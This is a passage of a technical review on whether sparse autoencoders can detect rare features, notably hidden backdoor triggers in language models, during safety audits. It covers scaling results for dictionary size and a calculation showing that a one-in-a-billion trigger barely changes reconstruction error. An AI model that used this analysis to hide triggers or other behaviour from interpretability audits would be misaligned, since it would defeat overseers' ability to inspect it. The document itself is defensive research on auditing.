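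Two of the assumptions also fit triggers poorly. A trigger that always accompanies some other feature violates the second assumption. The third requires weak activations to be about as common as strong ones, but a reliable trigger is either strongly active or inactive.

### How slowly the guarantee grows

The theorem gives definite growth rates if firing rates follow a power law, with $p_i$ proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. For $\alpha$ above 1, the tail mass is roughly proportional to $m^{1-\alpha}/(\alpha-1)$. Putting this into the condition and solving for $i$ shows that the guarantee covers a number of features proportional to

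$$m^{\,1-1/\alpha}$$

| Exponent $\alpha$ | Growth of the guaranteed number | Value at a million latents | Extra latents needed to double it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $m^{1/2}$ | 1,000 | 4 times as many |
| 1.5 | $m^{1/3}$ | 100 | 8 times as many |
| 1.2 | $m^{1/6}$ | 10 | 64 times as many |
| 1 | none | – | – |

When the exponent is 1, the tail mass is proportional to $\log(M/m)$, where $M$ is the total number of features. If the dictionary size $m$ grows in proportion to $M$, the tail mass stays constant and the guaranteed number does not grow.

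The values in the third column must be multiplied by an unknown, possibly tiny factor that depends on $C$. Following the steps of the proof with only eight active features per input gives a $C$ above $10^{180}$. No realistic dictionary could meet the condition with a constant that large, so the theorem shows the trend but can't be used to count features in an actual dictionary.

In simulations, Peng and colleagues found that trained SAEs recover a far larger share of features than the theorem guarantees. They placed 4,096 made-up features in 512 dimensions, with eight active at a time, and trained dictionaries of various sizes on about a billion examples each. But in most of these simulations, even the rarest features would have occurred thousands of times. The simulations tested how features compete for latents, and they provide little evidence about features that hardly ever occur.

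### Tests on real embeddings

If larger dictionaries keep the common features and add rarer ones, many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in all larger ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn a whole text into a single vector, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million of these vectors, and counted two latents as matching if the cosine similarity between their directions was at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 45°.

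In the dictionaries of size 4,096, 72.6% of latents for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the Nemotron model persisted, meaning that they had a match in every larger dictionary. At size 32,768, 48.5% persisted for Gemini and 38.9% for Nemotron. More common latents were more likely to persist. At sizes from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80% to 92% of the time.

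Dictionaries trained on different collections of text also partly agreed, with matches for 26% to 59% of their latents. Directions from principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, matched at most 15% of the time and usually about 1%, so similar data alone doesn't explain the agreement between dictionaries. The latents that matched again tended to be common in both collections.

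The rarer latents in a dictionary depend more on chance. When Peng and colleagues retrained the Gemini dictionaries from different random starting points, 91.8% of the latents matched at size 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and only 54.5% at 32,768. Each run might have learned different real rare features, and an auditor could then recover more of them by training many dictionaries and pooling the results. Some of the unmatched latents could also be artefacts of training. Matching latents across runs does not distinguish these possibilities, and even a latent that appears in every run could reflect a shared bias.

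These results support the idea that dictionaries learn common features first. Their main weakness for this question is that they come from text-embedding vectors, which differ from a chat model's activation vectors. Activation vectors change from token to token and control what the model writes next. Peng and colleagues call a test on internal activations a natural next step.

Nelson and colleagues measured how much dictionaries trained on internal activations change between training runs. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active at a time, on the 768-dimensional activation vectors of Pythia-160M. When they paired up the latents from two runs, the average cosine similarity between partners was 0.81. But of the latents active on a given token in at least one run, only about 40% were active in both. An auditor who examined the latents active on a suspicious output might therefore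 see a different list after retraining.

They also proved that two dictionaries must nearly agree if several conditions hold, including varied combinations of latents, a form of restricted isometry and a low reconstruction error on almost every input. The last condition is hard to meet for rare features because training lowers the average error, and the error can still be large on the few tokens that contain a trigger.

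### Features that occur only with another feature

Some features occur only when a broader one does. Every labrador is a dog, so a feature for labradors is never active without the feature for dogs. In *absorption*, the latent for the broad feature stops firing on some inputs where the narrow feature is active, because a latent for the narrow feature also represents the broad one.

The sparsity penalty favors combining a specific feature with the general feature that always accompanies it. If the dog and labrador features have perpendicular directions of length 1 and are both active with strength 1, two separate latents would have a total strength of 2. One latent pointing halfway between them could produce the same vector with a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, which reduces the penalty by 0.59λ. The dictionary therefore does better with one latent for labradors that includes "dog" and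 another for all other dogs. Dorrell proved more generally that an optimal dictionary with this kind of penalty never contains a latent that fires only while another is active. In an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, none of 14 million pairs of latents violated this condition on the kind of text used for training.

Absorption makes the broad latent misleading, but it does not necessarily hide the narrow feature. In the example, an auditor can still find a latent that fires on labradors. A rare feature is more likely to be missed if it gets no latent of its own. The broad feature's latent then has to represent both, and its best direction leans towards the rare feature by roughly the fraction of the broad feature's tokens on which the rare one is active. If a trigger is a particular date that makes up one in 100,000 of the dates in the sample, the latent for dates will lean towards it by about 0.00001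 and would look to an auditor like an ordinary latent for dates.

Peng and colleagues argue that large enough dictionaries can have latents for both the broad and the narrow feature. Their theory limits the number of active latents instead of their total strength, so merging features has no advantage once the limit is high enough for every active feature to have its own latent. They proved a version of the recovery principle for families of one broad feature and two narrow ones, assuming that each narrow feature accounts for at least a fixed share of the broad feature's activity. The theorem's constant grows as that share shrinks, so the theorem is of little use for recovering a rare trigger, even if the feature it accompanies is very common.

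Their experiments with words beginning with "a" show both effects. In a Gemini dictionary of size 2,048, the best latent for the letter fired on every word beginning with "ah" but on only 24% of those beginning with "ab", which had their own latent. At size 131,072, the latent for "a" fired on at least 93% of the words in each of the four groups shown, and the groups also had their own latents. When the smaller dictionaries were allowed as many active latents at a time as the largest, the dip disappeared. Absorption in these dictionaries seems to come mainly from allowing too few active latents, although all of these word groups are common compared with a backdoor trigger.

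An auditor could get some warning of poor coverage by running a dictionary on unfamiliar text. Dorrell ran the GPT-2 dictionary on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and found pairs of latents that broke the condition. One latent that represented islands and beaches in ordinary web text fired on nested indentation in code. An unfamiliar trigger might likewise activate latents whose usual meaning is unrelated to it.

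### When training misses even common features

The theory assumes that training finds a nearly optimal dictionary. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested this assumption on artificial data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. Most features were active on one sample in 32. In some settings, some features were active only together with a partner, on one sample in 1,024. The training set had 262,144 samples, so even these rarer features each occurred about 256 times.

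None of the 200 SAEs in the main experiment recovered all the features, and none had a latent that met the test for merging two features. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but most of their latents pointed in different directions from the features. For each feature, Plascencia found the latent with the highest cosine similarity to it. The median of these similarities averaged between 0.47 and 0.73 across settings, far below the 0.95 required for recovery. Doubling the training raised the highest average only from 0.727 to 0.729. None of another 3,300 SAEs, trained with the more usual small random batches, recovered all the features either.

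The SAEs could do this because they activated too many latents at a time, about 10 to 28 times the right fraction of the dictionary. On average, at least 75 latents were active, more than the number of dimensions. That many directions can add up to almost any vector in the space, even if they don't match the true features.

Low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has found the right features, even common ones. But the experiment does not show that SAEs for language models fail in the same way. The SAEs in the studies by Nelson and by Peng used 32 to 128 active latents in 768 to 4,096 dimensions, so they could not reproduce arbitrary vectors. Plascencia also tested only the plain SAE with a penalty on total strength. The narrower features were both rarer and tied to a partner, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of rarity and co-occurrence.

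Using too few latents causes a different problem. Peng and colleagues cite work by David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso on how the wrong setting leads an SAE to learn the wrong directions. If a sidewalk and a tree usually appear together and the dictionary can use only one latent for them, training encourages a combined "sidewalk-tree" latent. Peng and colleagues suspect this happened in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, where the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge has a similar direction to those for Alcatraz and the Presidio. They think the sparsity penalty was too high and that each of these latents mixes a particular place with a general San Francisco feature.

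The right number of active latents also seems to depend on the size of the dictionary. In the Gemini dictionary of size 4,096, raising the limit from 32 active latents to 128 reduced the share of latents that persisted in all larger dictionaries from 72.6% to 58.7%. An auditor does not know the true number of active features, which probably varies from token to token.

### Rare features also take longer to learn

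Even if giving a feature its own latent would lower the training loss, that latent may not become accurate before training ends. Suppose a feature occurs in a fraction $p$ of inputs, and a latent fires at the right times with strength 1, but its direction $d$ differs from the feature's direction $w$. The average error is $p\,\lVert d-w \rVert^2$, and its gradient, which determines how far each training step moves $d$, is $2p\,(d-w)$. A feature that occurs a thousand times less often therefore gets steps a thousand times smaller.

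Vafaii and colleagues analysed how long learning takes when features' activation rates follow a power law with exponent $\alpha$. With $n$ features, plain gradient descent takes at least $n^\alpha$ times as long to learn the slowest direction as the fastest. Adam, the optimiser used to train most SAEs, partly compensates by rescaling the steps, and in a simplified analysis the ratio is at least $n^{\alpha/2}$. For 16,384 features and an exponent of 1, the ratio is at least 16,384 with gradient descent and at least 128 with Adam.

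Their remedy is the *natural gradient*, which measures a change in the dictionary by how much it changes the model's predictions about the data. For a rare feature, this amounts to dividing the step by the feature's expected firing rate. They proved that all directions then improve at the same rate if the expected rates and co-occurrences match those in the current batch of data. The proof holds the latent strengths fixed, so it does not cover the early stage before any latent fires for a feature. The correction also cannot help if the feature's trigger is absent from the data, because it then has nothing to amplify.

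Vafaii and colleagues built this correction into BeFOND, a new kind of dictionary that has no encoder. It finds the latent strengths in repeated steps, during which latents with overlapping directions suppress one another. The change in how the dictionary learns its directions may matter more than the change in how it finds the strengths. Vafaii and colleagues cite controlled experiments by Barin-Pacela and others in which a better way of finding the strengths did not close the gap in feature recovery when the SAE's learned directions were kept the same.

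They tested BeFOND on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso with artificial features whose directions and activations are known. The version they used has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and every dictionary has 16,384 latents, enough in principle for one per feature. One of the scores, Rare F1, measures how well the latents detect the rarest quarter of the features, penalising both misses and false alarms.

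BeFOND scored best on rare features, on all features and on the accuracy of the directions. This suggests that better training can recover rare features that ordinary SAEs miss even when they have enough latents. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the natural gradient, since BeFOND also finds the latent strengths differently. The scores come from a million held-out samples, so they are weak evidence about features that occur once in a billion.

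On Gemma-2-2B, a BeFOND dictionary with 524,288 latents matched Gemma Scope at detecting known concepts with a single latent, after training on about 6 million tokens rather than Gemma Scope's 8 billion. But a shorter training run includes fewer examples of rare features. A feature that occurs on one token in a billion has a 0.6% chance of appearing at all in 6 million tokens.

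## How dictionary size limits the concepts found

If dictionaries learn common features first, a larger dictionary should also learn rarer ones. The best measurements of how much rarer come from three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. All three covered the same layer, halfway through the model, and had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents.

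Many latents in the larger dictionaries never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens of text. These latents are called *dead*, and the rest are called *alive*. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents were dead, which left about 12 million alive.

### Which concepts had a latent

To test for a concept, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. The model wrote an explanation of each latent from the text it fired on, and a person judged whether any explanation was specifically about the concept.

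Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but this search found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary. The true share could be somewhat higher, because the search would miss a borough whose latent ranked sixth.

Templeton and colleagues then took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. Common names almost always had a latent and rare ones usually did not, with a similar cut-off in all four categories. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents in the dictionary.

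| Latents | Share dead | Alive latents | One over alive latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million | 1 in 1.03 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

Templeton and colleagues tentatively connect this to Zipf's law, a common pattern in which the $i$th most common item is about $1/i$ as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary has one latent for each of the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest concept it includes has a frequency proportional to $1/N$. This is far better than the recovery principle's guarantee, which is no growth at all under Zipf's law.

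By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion alive latents. This extrapolation is rough, because the three dictionaries measured span only an 11-fold range, and a billion is about 85 times the number of alive latents in the largest. The cut-off is also gradual, so some concepts below it still have a latent.

The frequencies measure how often each name appears, which can differ from how often a feature fires. A feature for a city might also fire on descriptions that never name it. The counts also include false matches, such as the verb "lead" being counted as the element.

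Checking a billion-latent dictionary would require a larger text sample. A latent that perfectly detected a one-in-a-billion feature would have a 1% chance of firing in 10 million tokens, so it would almost certainly count as dead. Some of the 22 million dead latents in the largest dictionary could in principle be such detectors, but most probably failed to train properly, because better training methods have since removed most dead latents.

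### What a missing latent means

The dictionaries' training data closely resembled Claude's own, so a name that was rare in one was usually rare in the other. Templeton and colleagues therefore could not tell whether a name's frequency in Claude's data or in the dictionary's data mattered. Claude may have had no separate feature for some of the rare concepts, in which case the dictionary missed nothing. With a planted backdoor, the two frequencies differ, so only the frequency in the dictionary's data limits what an auditor can find.

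Templeton and colleagues also warned that a reconstruction can contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Such combinations help reproduce the activation vector, but they help an auditor much less. If a trigger appears only as an unusual combination of two ordinary latents, an auditor who reads through the dictionary will see both but have no reason to consider them together.

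### How many features might be missing

Chris Olah, who worked on the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, made a rough estimate in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, that Claude probably has more than a billion features. A dictionary with 13 million features had entries for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah assumed at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood and concluded that Claude probably had at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary. Features for memorised passages of text could add many more.

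Olah compared these features to dark matter, in the original sense of matter astronomers could not observe except through its influence. Without a breakthrough, it might be effectively impossible to find features rarer than some level. Olah considered the critical open question to be whether a much more efficient kind of dictionary learning exists.

The estimate assumes that each place has its own feature. Claude might instead represent a coffee shop by combining features for its neighbourhood, its type of business and the words in its name. The number of facts a model knows is therefore only weak evidence of how many features it has.

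Olah also remarked that the rare features are less important because they are uncommon. This is true when explaining a model's average behaviour, but in an audit, the harm done by each activation also matters. A feature that fires once in a billion tokens does as much expected harm as one that fires once in ten thousand if each activation is 100,000 times as harmful. A feature for a coffee shop won't be that harmful, but a trigger that makes a model sabotage important software might be.

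A feature's frequency in ordinary text can also be a poor guide to how often it activates in use. Someone who knows a backdoor's trigger can enter it whenever they like. Even without deliberate triggering, a feature that activates on one in a billion tokens will activate about a thousand times a day in a model that processes a trillion tokens a day.

The toy model of superposition gives another reason to doubt Olah's remark. Its network kept a very rare feature only if errors on that feature raised the training loss enough, so the rare features that survive training may tend to be the ones that matter a lot when they are active. Mattering here means affecting the training loss, which is different from being dangerous. Olah's remark is still probably true of most rare features, but that would be a bad reason to leave them out of a safety audit.

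### Diminishing returns from size

*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) measured how reconstruction improves with dictionary size on activation vectors from OpenAI's GPT-4. The largest dictionary had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of its latents were dead, compared with up to 90% in tests without countermeasures. The two countermeasures were initializing each latent's encoder weights to its decoder direction and adding a loss term that trained dead latents to reproduce the reconstruction error. With about 15 million alive latents, this dictionary was effectively larger than the 34-million-latent one for Claude. Shi and colleagues point out that a low share of dead latents shows that a dictionary uses its latents, but not that they match the model's features.

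Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the lowest unexplained variance they could reach with a given amount of computing power:

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

Here $C$ is the computing power used to train the dictionary, as a fraction of what OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-4. A thousand times as much computing power reduces the second term by only 44%. The constant term means that, if the curve holds, 9% of the variance would remain unexplained with any amount of computing power.

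They also fitted a formula for dictionaries trained until they stopped improving, which depends on the number of latents $n$ and the number active at a time. For 128 active latents, it works out to roughly

$$L(n) = 0.18 + 2.1\,n^{-0.22}$$

This gives an unexplained variance of 28% for a million latents, 23% for 16 million and 20% for a billion. The constants in the two formulas differ by a factor of two, so neither is a precise limit. Both formulas fit clearly better with a constant than without one.

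Rare features probably don't explain the constant, since ever larger dictionaries would gradually pick them up. Gao and colleagues suggest that it comes from noise or from structure that a list of directions cannot capture.

The curves also give very little information about how many rare features a dictionary is missing. The hypothetical layer from earlier has 100 active features of strength 1 and a trigger of strength 1.25. If a dictionary for that layer missed 100 million features as strong as the trigger, each active on one token in a billion, its unexplained variance would rise by only about 0.16 percentage points.

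The information that dictionaries leave out affects the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activation vectors with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent dictionary, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of the computing power. They also found that larger language models need more latents to reach the same unexplained variance, so a dictionary that is large enough for one model may be too small for its larger successor.

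### Where the extra latents go

A larger dictionary can use its extra latents for new concepts or for more specific versions of concepts a smaller one already has. Among the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, the smallest had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. Templeton and colleagues also found a group of latents about earthquakes in the two larger dictionaries, but no counterpart in the smallest.

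Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, used a method called *SAE stitching* to separate the two uses. They add one latent from a large dictionary to a smaller one and check whether the reconstruction improves. If it does, the latent carries information the smaller dictionary lacked, and they call it *novel*. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information and the stitched version counts it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so for GPT-2 small they instead classed a latent as novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary.

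In a comparison of dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the larger one were novel. The other 879 represented roughly the same information as the smaller dictionary's 768, so most of the added capacity went to new information. One novel latent fired on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the small dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. On text where this latent was active, the small dictionary's error was 22% higher than elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's was 13% higher. The pattern was similar on average across all 657 novel latents. The small dictionary had therefore missed some information entirely and approximated some of it badly.

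"Make sure" is a common phrase, and these dictionaries are very small. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models, using dictionaries with at most 98,304 latents. They showed that small dictionaries are incomplete, but they did not estimate how many features a dictionary with millions of latents misses.

Leask and colleagues also found that many latents in larger dictionaries are combinations of simpler ones. If a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, a small dictionary might learn six latents, one for each colour and shape. A larger one can learn nine, one for each coloured shape, because the sparsity penalty favours merged latents, as in the labrador example. To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts such as science, fame and Germany. With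 only 2,304 entries, this second dictionary explained 55% of the variance of the directions. Some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary may therefore add no new features.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes another way to use up latents. A *feature manifold* is a feature whose values form a curve or surface instead of lying along one direction. For example, the days of the week form a circle in GPT-2's activations. A dictionary can cover a circle with a few latents, or with dozens that each cover a short arc, and the extra latents reduce the loss a little.

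Because the manifold may be common, this small improvement can reduce the average loss more than learning a rare feature would. Suppose a manifold is active on one token in a hundred, and one more latent reduces the loss by 0.001 on each of those tokens. The average reduction is 0.00001 per token. A new latent that reduces the loss by 1 each time its feature appears has a smaller average effect if the feature appears on fewer than one token in 100,000.

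Michaud and colleagues model the choice by assuming that the $i$th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on a feature with $n$ latents is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

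In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were single directions. A dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features because it used nearly all its latents on the manifold.

It is unclear whether real dictionaries behave this way. Michaud and colleagues speculate from the firing rates of Gemma Scope latents that $\alpha$ is between 0.5 and 0.7. When they trained SAEs on points spread over hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was about 0.05. With that $\beta$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, ten times as many latents would find only about five times as many features. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature could be active at different strengths, the SAEs stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider this the more realistic case and the strongest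 argument against the worry. They also found few near-duplicate directions in Gemma Scope, although there should be many if latents were crowded onto a manifold.

The Claude 3 Sonnet measurements cannot show whether a dictionary wastes latents on manifolds or uses one latent per concept, because the two would give nearly the same results. In the model by Michaud and colleagues, a dictionary of $N$ latents that wastes some on manifolds reaches features down to a frequency proportional to $N^{-(1+\beta)}$, which is almost the same as $1/N$ when $\beta$ is small. With one latent per concept, Zipf's law gives a limit of roughly $1/N$. Either way, reaching a one-in-a-billion feature would take about a billion latents.

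### Changing the data instead of the size

An auditor who knows which subject to worry about can make that subject common in the dictionary's training data. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, call a dictionary trained this way a *specialised SAE*. They started with 9,200 tokens of physics text and found 13.9 million tokens of similar passages in a large collection of web text. They then continued training an existing Gemma-2b dictionary, which had 16,384 latents, on these passages. Each run took less than 12 hours on four graphics processors.

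For comparison, they continued training the same dictionary on the full web collection. They then checked whether each word in physics papers was among the ten words that any single latent most strongly pushed the model to write. The specialised dictionary covered many more of the rare words, often physics terms, and its reconstructions of physics text disturbed the model's predictions less. Experiments with toxic text gave similar results. A latent that promotes a rare word may not detect the corresponding concept, so the wider word coverage is indirect evidence that the specialised dictionary found more rare features.

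The experiment helps answer the question that Templeton and colleagues could not. It used the same language model in both cases and changed only the dictionary's data, so frequency in that data seems to matter in its own right.

Training on passages selected for a concept could let a much smaller dictionary find it. Suppose a concept occurs once in a billion tokens, and an auditor searches a trillion tokens and gathers every passage that mentions it. Those passages would contain the concept about 1,000 times. If they made up a training set of 14 million tokens, the concept would occur once every 14,000 tokens. If the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet also held here, a dictionary could find the concept with about 14,000 alive latents instead of a billion.

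Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training objective, to give more weight to the tokens that the dictionary reconstructs worst. If $L_j$ is the loss on token $j$ in a batch of $N$ tokens, they minimise

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} e^{\,tL_j}\right)$$

This is close to the ordinary average when $t$ is near zero and close to the largest loss in the batch when $t$ is very large. They argue that avoiding the worst case is the right aim for safety, and report that the resulting latents detect more concepts but give less precise control over each one.

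This objective would help with a trigger only if the trigger's tokens had unusually large errors. In the hypothetical layer, missing the trigger adds about 1.6 to the squared error. If the dictionary leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained, the squared error on a typical token is already about 25, so the extra 1.6 would hardly stand out.

The main limitation of specialised SAEs is that the auditor needs examples to start the search. They suit audits for known dangers, such as knowledge of biological weapons, but are much less useful when the auditor knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour. No search can retrieve an arbitrary string of characters that does not occur in the collection.

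Extra passes over the same text cannot add a missing feature either. The relevant number is how many different activation vectors the training data contains, which *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) separates from how many times training presents them. Much research still uses modest samples, such as the 500 million tokens in the full-data runs of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

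### The largest dictionaries and their cost

Published dictionaries seem to have stopped growing since 2024. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4o, which had 2.1 million latents, far fewer than the earlier one for GPT-4, although it was trained on 136 billion tokens. In *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues released dictionaries of up to about a million latents for Google's Gemma 3 models. The rule from Claude 3 Sonnet can be used to estimate roughly which concepts all these dictionaries can find, though nobody has tested it on the other models.

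| Source | Model | Latents | Concept frequency with about a 50% chance of a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million, 12 million alive | 1 in 12 million |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million, 15 million alive | 1 in 15 million |
| *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | GPT-4o | 2.1 million | 1 in 2.1 million at best |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 | 1 million | 1 in a million at best |

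*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *cross-layer transcoder*, a dictionary that learns to imitate the computations in a model's layers instead of reconstructing activation vectors. Anthropic built one with 30 million latents for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These latents are spread over all the layers, so each layer has far fewer.

Training a million latents for a small model now takes fairly little computing hardware. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* (chanind-goodfire, 2026), a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, showed that 1,048,576 latents for Gemma-2-2B can train on a single H100 graphics processor. Each step covered 4,096 tokens and took 0.78 seconds, so a billion tokens would take a little over two days. The test lasted only 200 steps, which is enough to show that the dictionary fits in memory but not to assess its quality.

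A dictionary of a billion latents for a single layer with 4,096 dimensions would have about 8 trillion parameters, because each latent needs an encoder vector and a decoder vector. With an ordinary encoder, computing which latents fire on one token would take roughly as much arithmetic as running a dense language model with 4 trillion parameters on that token.

The dictionary would also need more data. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each feature, the data has to grow in proportion to the number of latents. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens for 16 million latents, so proportional growth would require about 2.4 trillion tokens for a billion latents. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew more slowly, roughly as $n^{0.65}$ for $n$ latents, which would give about 570 billion.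 They point out that this trend must break eventually, because the number of examples per latent would fall towards zero.

Collecting this much data is feasible for a large company. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes recording one layer's activation vectors from the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking. Ten machines with eight graphics processors each could process 3 billion tokens in six hours, and the compressed result took up about 33 terabytes. At those rates, a trillion tokens would take 83 days and fill about 11 petabytes.

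The usual tests also give developers little reason to train larger dictionaries. Chanind-goodfire compared dictionaries with 32,768 to 524,288 latents on 113 classification tasks. Each task used *probes*, simple classifiers trained on labelled examples, to detect a property from a few latents. The scores were nearly the same at every dictionary size. Tasks like these mostly involve common properties, so they would not show whether the larger dictionaries had found more rare features. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends dictionaries with about 262,000 latents to most users, although the release includes larger ones. McDougall and colleagues say that measuring how much SAEs miss, and how much this matters in practice, is an open problem.

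## What the reconstruction error contains

The third step of the argument is that the reconstruction error does not reveal a missing feature. The error must still contain anything the dictionary leaves out, because the reconstruction and the error always add up to the activation vector. A token with an unrepresented trigger should therefore have more error than usual. Whether an auditor would notice depends on whether they measure the average error or the error on one token, and whether they measure the error's total size or its size along one direction.

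### One trigger among a hundred features

The hypothetical layer from earlier has 4,096 dimensions and 100 active features of strength 1 on each token, and a reliable trigger needs a strength of about 1.25. Because the feature directions are nearly perpendicular, their squared strengths roughly add to give the squared length of the activation vector. The ordinary features contribute about 100, and the trigger adds $1.25^2 \approx 1.56$, or about 1.5% of the total.

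That is the trigger's share on its own token. If it appears on one token in a billion, its share of the average variance is

$$\frac{1.56 \times 10^{-9}}{100} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-11}$$

or 1.6 parts in 100 billion. The dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, which is about 22 billion times as much. If two dictionaries differed only in whether they included the trigger, their unexplained variance would agree to ten decimal places.

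A missed trigger is easier to detect in the error on a single token, because the billion tokens without the trigger don't dilute it. Suppose the dictionary for the hypothetical layer also leaves 35% unexplained, so that a typical token, with a squared length of 100, has a squared error of 35. If the dictionary misses the trigger, the squared error on a token that contains it rises to about 36.6.

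An auditor can notice that change only if ordinary tokens have very similar errors. Suppose the error consists of features the dictionary missed, and their number varies at random from token to token around an average of 35. The squared error then has a standard deviation of about 6, so the trigger shifts it by only a quarter of a standard deviation. A threshold low enough to catch half of all triggers would also flag about 40% of ordinary tokens.

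Someone who knows the trigger's direction can detect the trigger far more easily, by taking the dot product of that direction with the activation vector. The trigger's signal is then eight standard deviations above the interference. Using the error vector instead works even better if the dictionary has left the whole trigger in it, because the dictionary has already removed about two thirds of the interfering features.

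| Measurement | Ordinary token | Token with trigger | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation vector along the trigger's direction | 0 ± 0.16 | 1.25 | 8 |
| Error vector along the trigger's direction | 0 ± 0.09 | 1.25 | 13.5 |
| Squared length of the error vector | 35 ± 6 | 36.6 | 0.26 |

The squared length sums the ordinary error across all 4,096 dimensions, while the dot product includes only the part along one direction, which the auditor does not know.

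An auditor could search the error vectors for a direction along which they are nearly always close to zero and occasionally large. This is also dictionary learning, so it needs repeated examples too. Even an auditor who knew which tokens contained the trigger would need to average the errors on about 95 of them to get a cosine of 0.9 with the trigger's direction, compared with 270 using raw activation vectors. A typical sample would contain no such tokens.

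### How much of the error is predictable

These estimates treat the ordinary error as random, but *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that much of it is predictable in real dictionaries. An auditor who could predict the ordinary error on each token and subtract it would have a better chance of noticing any additional error.

Engels and colleagues studied 329 SAEs from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. The SAEs were trained on three open-weight models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and the largest SAE had about a million latents. The researchers ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each. They dropped the first 200 tokens of every passage, which are easier for SAEs to reconstruct, leaving about 247,000 activation vectors. They fitted their predictions on 150,000 of these and tested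 them on the other 97,000.

The first prediction was of the error's size. They looked for a single vector $a$ whose dot product with the activation vector, plus an offset, comes close to the squared error:

$$a \cdot h \;\approx\; \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

The usual score for such a prediction is $R^2$, the share of the variation it accounts for. $R^2$ was mostly between 70% and 95%, with lower values in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors such as token identity, the number of active latents and the length of the activation vector did much worse, except that token identity did better in the first few layers.

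Engels and colleagues explain this by supposing that the error consists mostly of features the SAE has not learned. If these features have perpendicular directions $w_i$, and each is either off or on at a fixed strength $s_i$, then $a = \sum_i s_i w_i$ predicts the squared error exactly, because each active feature contributes $s_i^2$ to both the dot product and the squared error.

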